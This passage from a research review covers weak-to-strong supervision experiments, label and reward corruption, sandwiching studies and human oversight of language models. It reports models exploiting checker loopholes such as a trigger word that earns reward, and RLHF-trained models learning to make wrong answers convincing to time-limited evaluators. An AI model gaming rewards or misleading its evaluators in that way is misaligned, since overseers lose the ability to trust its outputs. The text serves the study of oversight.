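On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor at the larger gap but helped at the smaller one. This is the reverse of the pattern in the original experiments. The task seems to matter at least as much as the size of the gap. With plain fine-tuning, a much better supervisor barely changed PGR on SciQ and CosmosQA but raised it from 4% to 18% on BoolQ.

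Lang, Huang and Li then trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. The student used its own answers where it was confident that it knew, and adjusted versions of the weak labels elsewhere. This gave the highest PGR in all six rows, from 15% on BoolQ to 65% on SciQ with GPT-2 as supervisor. However, the student used correct labels on other datasets to learn to judge its own knowledge, so the supervision was not entirely weak.

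In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence loss also did worse than plain fine-tuning at classifying Amazon reviews. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion one, the PGR was 31% with plain fine-tuning and 17% with the confidence loss. For Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, it was 53% and 27%. These percentages are sensitive to small changes in score because the capability gaps were only 1.6 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen2.5. With plain fine-tuning, the students gained 0.5 and 0.9 points over their supervisors.

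Jeon and colleagues' image results are more informative because they repeat the AlexNet experiment described earlier, with the same supervisor, ViT-B/8 student and photographs. Burns and colleagues got a PGR of 41.5%, while the average accuracies in Jeon and colleagues' paper give a PGR of about 61%. The two ceilings are within half a point of each other and the supervisors within two points, but Jeon and colleagues' student reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for Burns and colleagues' student. Jeon and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and length of training, whereas Burns and colleagues report a single learning rate and five passes through the data, which may or may not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, PGRs from two training recipes can differ by 20 points.

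In the standard procedure, the supervisor trains on correct answers to the same kind of items it will label. People supervising a new kind of AI work would not have had that practice, so the small model may be a better supervisor than they would be. Jeon and colleagues removed this advantage by training supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another. When the supervisor trained on ordinary photographs and labeled corrupted ones for the student, the student ended up worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. They also used three sets of wildlife, tissue and satellite images, in which the camera site, hospital or year differed between the supervisor's training images and the ones it labeled. Average PGR across these three sets was 1.8%.

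Distribution shift affected text less. When the shift was to reviews written by different people, PGR with plain fine-tuning ranged from 11% to 50%. The students also had more training data in these shifted experiments than in the unshifted ones, so the text results do not show that a shift is harmless.

Chat preferences have remained difficult. Jeon and colleagues tested them with newer Qwen models, measuring how often GPT-4o preferred the student's replies. Plain training gave a PGR of 23% when the supervisor had learned from the same kind of preferences. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study reached a similar figure with known methods, although the metrics differ.

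In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer and predict whether the answer is right. They trained it on one labelled collection of exam questions, then used it to choose which weak labels to keep on five other question-answering datasets. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor, 98% of the kept labels were correct. Students trained on them did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels.

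So a small model's mistakes on these tasks are largely predictable, given some ground truth from a related task and access to the model's internals. Confidence filters predicted them much less well. This predictability is convenient when small models act as supervisors, but it doesn't extend to people, because nobody can read a person's internal state in the same way.

### Two objections to small-model supervisors

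Burns and colleagues raise two objections to their own set-up, and both would make their results too optimistic.

One difference is that a future model that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. If a student can predict its supervisor's answer more easily than the true one, training on the supervisor's labels encourages it to imitate the supervisor.

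To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the item was correct and asked the student what it thought, so the student only had to repeat the stated opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

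This test is a deliberately extreme case, because a future model would have to infer a person's likely answer from the item itself and would sometimes guess wrong. The test shows how much perfect imitation would hurt performance, but not how close future models will come to it. The finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes doesn't settle that question either. Making these students larger improved them at the task without giving them any particular knowledge of their supervisors. With human supervisors, the same pretraining could make a model better both at the task and at predicting its supervisors' answers.

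The other objection, which also prompted the image experiment, is that the tasks may have leaked into pretraining. Burns and colleagues think that questions much like those in SciQ very probably appear in the pretraining text. That text would not contain similar examples of abilities beyond the human level, so those abilities might be harder to bring out. PGR in the image experiment was still 58% and 42%, so leakage is not necessary for a gain. But that experiment used a different task and different models, so it cannot show how much leakage inflated the language results.

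The student's accuracy before it sees any weak labels gives some idea of the possible size of the effect, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report it for their question-answering tasks. Their measure, Recovery, counts progress from the untrained student's accuracy, while PGR counts it from the supervisor's. The accuracies in this table are averages over five datasets for students trained on a random selection of weak labels, and the PGR column is calculated from them.

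| Supervisor and its accuracy | Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Ground truth | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student has a PGR of 83%, but it would have scored 81% with no training. The weak labels added less than one point of accuracy. The Qwen3 student, however, learned a good deal from its labels. Leakage is only one possible source of the untrained student's ability, and these figures don't identify the source. Burns and colleagues likewise found that, on many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well when prompted with five correct examples as after fine-tuning on ground truth.

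Chess is a partial check on this, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues' untrained models scored 0% on the puzzles under their evaluation. A Qwen3-0.6B supervisor with only 6.9% accuracy trained a 14-billion-parameter student to 38.1%, against 39.9% with correct labels, which is a PGR of about 95%. Unlike in the original chess experiments, PGR did not fall steadily as the students got larger. With OLMo2 models it did fall, from 67% for the smallest student to 35% and 38% for the larger two. Here too, the Qwen3 students may have learned the answer format from the labels as much as the chess, because a score of exactly 0% for every untrained model suggests that none of them answered in the required format.

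### Earlier checkpoints

An experimenter can also weaken a supervisor by training it less instead of giving it fewer parameters. An earlier checkpoint has the same architecture, size and vocabulary as the finished model, and its training data came from the same source. A smaller model can share the larger model's type of architecture and dataset, as in the GPT-4 family, but when the two models come from different developers, as in EleutherAI's replication, their training data differ.

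Besides being weaker than the student, an earlier checkpoint has seen less of the data and usually comes from a point in training when the model was still changing quickly. An experimenter who takes it from pretraining must fine-tune it on the task before it can label anything.

A small model and an earlier checkpoint of a large model could be wrong for different reasons. The small model may lack the capacity for a task, while the checkpoint has the capacity but has not yet learned the task. A student from the same training run as the checkpoint also has features that developed from the checkpoint's. If students copy the errors they can represent, they might copy more errors from a checkpoint than from an equally accurate small model. This is a guess from the theory and needs to be tested by experiment.

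*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on whether the errors really differ. It compares saved checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The comparisons are made at equal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Models with equal perplexity have equal average loss, and an early checkpoint of a large model can match a fully trained small model on this measure.

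Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes behaved similarly at equal perplexity. They sorted word predictions by whether they were improving, had levelled off or were getting worse during training. Large models first went through the same changes as small ones on the same words, then changed further. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks closely followed perplexity, regardless of model size.

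Xia and colleagues also found an exception by looking for text that small models rate as likely and large ones do not. They generated passages by favouring the predictions of the 125-million-parameter model and penalising those of a 30-billion-parameter one. The results were grammatical but made little sense. Early in training, all the models assigned such text a rising probability. That probability then levelled off for the smallest and fell for the larger ones. The researchers conclude that models with the same perplexity do not make entirely identical predictions.

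An early checkpoint of a large model and a small model with the same loss are probably similar supervisors on average, but it is still unknown whether they make the same mistakes. Two models can have the same average accuracy on 74 tasks and fail on different questions, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may hide patterns within individual tasks. They also studied only one family of models, before any fine-tuning.

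Small models are also more practical when an experimenter has to train the supervisor from scratch. At equal training compute, the smaller OPT models generally did better on the multiple-choice tasks than the larger ones, although the 125-million-parameter model was an exception. Reaching a given accuracy by stopping a large model early therefore takes more compute than training a small one. If a developer has already published the checkpoints, the experimenter can use them without any further training.

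Experiments that train a student on an earlier checkpoint's labels seem to be rare. Uzunoğlu and colleagues covered a special case by sometimes using the same pretrained model as both supervisor and student, so the supervisor was a copy of the student saved just before fine-tuning. On the question-answering tasks, OLMo2-1B improved from 43.1% to 49.0% by training on its own answers. Training on correct answers brought it to 49.6%, for a PGR of 91%. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 52.6% to 59.2% with its own answers and to 61.9% with correct answers, for a PGR of 71%.

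These labels cannot have added to the student's knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning probably made the model's answers more consistent or accustomed it to the form of the questions, and correct labels probably added little beyond that. The case is also unusual because the student starts exactly as accurate as its supervisor. If the supervisor were a checkpoint from early in pretraining, the student would start well ahead, and the checkpoint's labels could make it worse.

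Some newer methods use two checkpoints of the weak model. *Allspark* (2026) describes a recent trend towards passing on the change that a weak model learned instead of its whole behaviour. One method adds the difference between the weak model's output scores before and after training to the strong model's own scores. If the weak model was equally prone to a mistake before and after training, that mistake cancels out, so the strong model does not inherit it. Mistakes that the weak model picked up during training remain in the difference.

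## Labels corrupted by rule as supervision

Corrupted labels, unlike small models and checkpoints, let an experimenter choose which items the supervisor gets wrong. The table shows the three main kinds of corruption rule, applied to 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive.

| Kind of corruption | What the chance of a flip depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing, so it is the same for every item | Flip each label with probability 0.2 |
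| Class-dependent | Only the correct answer | Flip 35% of the negative labels and 5% of the positive ones |
| Item-dependent | The item itself | Flip the labels of the 200 longest reviews |

All three examples give labels that are about 80% accurate, but the mistakes fall in different places.

The method requires only the original dataset. The experimenter sets the error rate exactly and can change which items are mislabeled without changing how many. With a random rule, the experimenter can also repeat the flips to see how much the results vary by chance. However, any rule is only a guess about how a real supervisor fails.

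A small model's errors depend on the item being labeled. Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and they used corrupted labels to find out how much the difference matters.

### Errors the student can and cannot reproduce

Their first experiment used SciQ, the set of science questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved its internal features. They then trained linear probes on these features, which are simple classifiers that leave the model unchanged. Each weak supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k features. The student was a probe that could use those features and more, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

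Students trained on these labels did only slightly better than their supervisors. The students agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

They then replaced each supervisor's labels with correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels, because random flips average out over similar items.

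The third version mixed the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped varying fractions of the labels from a probe with 300 features. Students with access to all the features removed the random errors but kept the probe's own, so they were about as accurate as the probe had been before the flipping.

This result makes a PGR hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, a probe's labels are right 75% of the time, and flipping a fifth of them at random lowers their accuracy to 65%. If the ceiling is 85%, a student that gets back to 75% only by removing the noise the experimenter added has a PGR of 0.5, even though it has corrected none of the probe's own mistakes. People's labels probably also mix careless slips with consistent misconceptions, so a student could have a high PGR and still reproduce every misconception.

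Linear probes are a narrow test, but when Burns and colleagues also trained them on labels from a small model, across several language tasks, the trends resembled those from full fine-tuning.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

For their second experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the error rate of a particular small model. One set was the small model's own labels. For the other five, they flipped correct labels on:

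- random items
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

A simple calculation shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and the ceiling model is 90% accurate, with all of its mistakes among the 30% of items where its confidence is lowest. Suppose also that the student has the same knowledge as the ceiling model and copies each rule as well as it can, by giving the opposite of its own best answer wherever the rule applies. It cannot copy random flips because it cannot predict which labels are flipped.

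| Flipped items | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 1 |
| Ceiling model least sure | 80% | 0.5 |
| Longest prompts, if length is unrelated to difficulty | 66% | −0.2 |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | 60% | −0.5 |

The student does fairly well in the second row because it is often wrong on those items anyway, so reversing its answers does less harm. In the last row, every flipped label the student copies replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

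Real students copy these rules to different degrees, so these are not predictions. But Burns and colleagues found that PGR varied widely across label sets with the same accuracy. How much the methods meant to improve PGR helped also depended on which items were mislabeled.

Students overfitted to the errors much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels than when the labels came from a small model, presumably because length is easy to detect. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training.

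Some of the difference between the small model's labels and the other five sets may come from the format of the labels rather than from which items are wrong. In the standard procedure, a small model's labels are probabilities, while a flipped label is normally a plain yes or no. Comparisons among the five flipped sets avoid this problem.

Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to find error structures that generalise well, such as random noise. These structures are very unlike the human errors the researchers ultimately want to study.

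### Whether random flips are evidence about people

Alignment researchers have debated on a public forum what robustness to label noise shows. They started from an old worry that people who rate AI outputs make systematic mistakes, which a capable model could learn to predict. One side argued that these mistakes may cause some harm but are not obviously fatal. It pointed to image classifiers that stay accurate despite heavy label noise, even when the wrong labels favour a class that is easy to confuse with the right one, and to the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which larger students did better with the same supervisor.

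The other side replied that the image experiments never made a wrong class more common than the correct one. When a wrong class became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. This fits the majority-vote argument, in which a student copies a mistake only once it becomes the most common label. The image experiments did not include the worrying kind of human mistake, where most raters would choose the same wrong answer.

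The first side answered that labelling a "1" as a "7" often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described mistake. If regularity were the problem, accuracy should have dropped noticeably as such mistakes became more frequent. Another participant observed that accuracy did fall before wrong labels were as common as correct ones, and by more than a simple majority vote would predict. Each noisy label may carry less information, so the classifier effectively has less data.

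The point about the most common label is stronger, because randomly flipping labels shows only how much noise a student can average away with a given amount of data, not how often most people agree on the same wrong answer.

Experiments by Burns and colleagues give some support to both sides. Larger students repeated fewer of a small model's mistakes, but students quickly learned mistakes that were easy to predict, such as those on the longest prompts.

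One participant also described a case where greater ability could make the outcome worse. If a game has a loophole that scores points, a more capable model is more likely to find and use it.

### Corrupted rewards

Loopholes matter in reinforcement learning because the student produces the outputs that the supervisor judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models on mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each problem. An automatic checker gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their problem more likely. The checker acts as the supervisor, and an experimenter can corrupt its rewards much like labels.

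Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. Write ρ⁺ for the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Since training compares answers within a group, what matters is the difference:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

If 40% of rewards of both kinds are wrong, J is 0.2. The signal is weak but still favours correct answers. At 50% there is no signal, and beyond that training favours wrong answers.

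Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4. The direction of the errors also matters. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

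Errors that the student can trigger are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the survey, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the trigger was instead starting the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such harm, because the model gained too little from using it.

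A rule that affects 1% of the items in a fixed dataset still affects 1% of them at the end of training. But in reinforcement learning, the student can produce more and more of the outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, so the initial error rate is a poor predictor of the later one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

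### Random and wrong rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case of corruption by removing all information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
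| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, and incorrect rewards produced 83%. A student that copied the incorrect answers would have got worse. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured largely sound reasoning. The model also had to give its answer in a form the checker could read.

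The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. If most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, so were most of the penalised ones, and the effects of rewarding and penalising correct answers should cancel.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a feature of their training algorithm, GRPO, that limits how far an update can move the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Between those limits, random upward and downward pushes cancel. The algorithm drops upward pushes above 0.6 and downward pushes below 0.4, so the token's probability tends to return to the middle. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so on average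 the token's probability drifts upwards. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, even though it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers, compared with 28% of the rest. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, by making it begin with a sentence saying that it would use Python. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

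Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

### Disputes about the cause

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, both rates were 0%.

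They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that contamination explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because different kinds of reasoning help with long calculations and competition problems.

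The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardised evaluations.

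In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both main explanations. They derive bounds suggesting that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, and argue that it mainly makes a model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. The effect may therefore depend on how well the model suits the task, which could reconcile the findings about Llama.

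More recent work also suggests that the starting model matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two starting models on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

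### How much of a gain comes from the supervisor

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so none of the 21.4 points can come from the supervisor's knowledge, whichever explanation of the gain is right. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues state that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

An experimenter can use a run with random rewards as a control. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the full gain. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind, along with tests on several model families.

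The subtraction is only approximate. The format reward carries some information because it favours answers that follow instructions, yet training with it gained 7.6 points less than training with the random reward. Different rewards can strengthen different behaviours, so a single control run does not isolate the value of the information in a reward. Results with random rewards also vary between runs, so a control run that scores high by chance could hide a real contribution from that information.

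PGR has a similar weakness because it does not compare the student with one trained on uninformative labels. The chess students of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for instance, may have improved partly by learning the answer format. Training another copy of the student on random legal moves in the same format would help separate this improvement from what the student learned from the supervisor's moves.

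## People without expertise or time as supervisors

Experimenters can also recruit people as supervisors, instead of using small models or corruption rules as substitutes, if they can find a task on which those people are less reliable than the model could be. The usual design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). GPT-3's training text contained far more about symptoms and remedies than most people know, yet the model tended to answer health questions as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than such a model could get the best advice it can give, and how they could tell whether they had it.

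Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Experts first provide demonstrations and feedback for fine-tuning the model, and the resulting performance sets the standard. The experimenter then tries to reach that standard using only non-experts. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes short functions, or people who know no French might supervise translation from English into French with only a dictionary.

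The non-experts may split the work or use models that explain technical terms and summarise papers. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed that no data from the experts should enter the non-experts' training process.

An experimenter could compute a PGR for this original version, using the model trained by experts as the ceiling and the one trained by non-experts as the student.

One commenter on the post doubted that the problem has a good solution. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet the commenter would still expect an owner with legal training to get a much better contract. Cases like this are also harder to score, because the right answer depends on what the supervisor wants, and an expert in the subject would need to know that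 too.

### Three ways to weaken a person

Cotra's examples rely on people who lack expertise. Another commenter suggested using people who could do the task, but giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. These methods can produce equally low accuracy but probably lead to different mistakes.

People who lack expertise may share a misconception and so give the same wrong answer however long they think. They may also be unable to tell which of their answers are doubtful. If most of them give the same wrong answer to a recognisable kind of question, a student will copy it, according to the majority-vote argument.

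People who lack time would get many of the items they miss right if they could work for longer. Some of their mistakes depend on which part of the material they happened to check, and a student can average those away. But hurried people also take shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is long or confident, and a student can learn to predict the resulting mistakes from the answer itself. Time limits are easy to impose on hired workers, and at least one study uses both time-limited workers and small models as supervisors.

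When an experimenter withholds information from a person, that person should make mistakes mainly on items that depend on it. A person with no other information can only guess, and the errors from guessing mostly cancel out over many labels. But if a model describes the missing material, the person's mistakes will tend to follow the model's.

The methods overlap in practice. For example, a person given five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes twenty minutes to read can't read most of it, but can choose which parts to read.

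### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified sandwiching experiment on two multiple-choice tasks. The first, MMLU, draws on practice questions for school, university and professional exams, so most participants lacked the expertise to answer many of them. The second, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer these questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but participants had only five minutes.

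Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each task. The participants could freely question a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. They could also restart the conversation, which cleared the earlier exchange from the assistant's input. For each question, they chose an answer and stated their confidence in it.

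Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Because the unassisted questions came last, any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful. The interface also showed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

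Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for performing too well. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU, compared with an average of 57% for the four who remained, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, compared with 49% for the rest. Both did better than the model, so they were not weak supervisors. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. The supervisors in this study were therefore weak partly because of how they were selected, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing these participants makes it harder to see cases where the assistant does not help.

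| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, unassisted | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

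The votes are weighted by confidence. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the version that a separate preference model scored highest. On MMLU, the prompt also included five questions with their answers.

On average, a person with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the best result from the model alone. Compared with people working unassisted, they scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY. The group vote on QuALITY had the largest gain, 36 points. Each condition had only 100 questions, so a group's score could easily be off by four or five points. Chance cannot explain the 36-point gain, but it might account for a good part of the group's 12-point gain on MMLU.

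The last row is also a loose standard, because the MMLU figure is a hypothetical score for a committee of experts and the QuALITY figure comes from teams of readers with no time limit.

Voting gives some information about whether the participants made the same mistakes. Without the assistant, it removed 21% of the average individual's error on MMLU, probably because different people know different things, but only 3% on QuALITY, as one would expect if everyone was guessing on the same questions. With the assistant, voting removed 11% of the error on MMLU and 40% on QuALITY. Perhaps participants who asked the assistant about the same fact tended to get the same wrong answer, while those who asked about a story found different passages. Four people per task are too few to settle this, but the assistant seems to have changed which mistakes participants shared as well as how many they made.

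### Confidence and misplaced trust

The assistant also made participants more confident.

| Task and condition | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, unassisted | 54% | 57% |
| MMLU, with the assistant | 80% | 75% |
| QuALITY, unassisted | 38% | 49% |
| QuALITY, with the assistant | 75% | 77% |

On QuALITY, participants were underconfident without the assistant, and using it brought their confidence close to their accuracy. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Bowman and colleagues also measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. With the assistant, this gap rose from 6 to 12 points on MMLU and fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY.

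The group votes were much too confident. On MMLU, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so they included about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, about 11 of the group's 14 mistakes came with maximum confidence. Discarding the less confident answers would therefore have left most of the mistakes in.

The voting rule is probably part of the problem, because it multiplies the participants' probabilities as if they had reached their answers independently. Four people who are each 80% sure of the same answer produce a combined confidence above 99.9%, which is far too high if all four got the answer from the same assistant.

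The instructions warned participants that the assistant made mistakes and tended to stick to them. Participants learned to rely on it for facts but not for arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, many asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, to see whether the answers were consistent. Participants averaged two restarts per question on MMLU but only 0.1 on QuALITY, probably because of the time limit.

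Restarting the conversation reveals a mistake only if the assistant does not repeat it. One question was about which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The assistant said in one conversation that it was democratic leadership, and in a new conversation it rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership. The participant chose "democratic". Someone who knew the experiment would have noticed the mistake, but a non-expert could only check whether the assistant was consistent.

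### A different quantity from PGR

Unlike in Cotra's version, the participants did not train the assistant, and an answer key replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues also point out that revealing the answers spared participants one of the hardest parts of oversight, judging when a method has become reliable enough to use.

The score therefore measures the accuracy of a person who can consult the model on every question, and the 36 points are an improvement in the supervisor rather than in a student.

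PGR cannot be calculated from these results, because Bowman and colleagues did not train the model on ground truth to find its ceiling. The capability gap in their experiment is therefore unknown. Assisted people could even beat such a ceiling, because they can add knowledge of their own. A similar figure can be calculated by using the expert estimate in place of the ceiling. Going from one unassisted person to one assisted person covers 55% of the distance to the expert estimate on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Measured from the best result of the model alone, the figures are 40% and 37%.

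Bowman and colleagues expect that developers could train the model on the assisted answers. This may work, since those answers are more accurate than the model's own. But how much the model improves would depend on which mistakes remain. If a participant was wrong because the model was wrong, training on that answer would reinforce the model's mistake.

### Errors that change with the model being judged

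When people judge a model's answers, their mistakes depend partly on how the model presents those answers, whereas a corruption rule, or a small model that labels a fixed dataset, gives the same labels whichever student trains on them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. The evaluators had relevant skills but little time. For QuALITY, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument for that answer. For APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.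 The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

The evaluators' own verdicts were not used as the reward, because collecting them during training would have cost too much. Wen and colleagues used three automatic substitutes instead:

- a general reward model, trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies
- a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions
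- for programs, a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each problem

They chose the last one because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

In the table, the error rate covers all judgements. The false-positive rate is how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

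| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

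Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few unusually gullible people cannot explain the increase. The evaluators also put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training. Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise actual correctness, and those models' wrong answers fooled people much less often. The increase therefore seems to depend on what the training rewarded.

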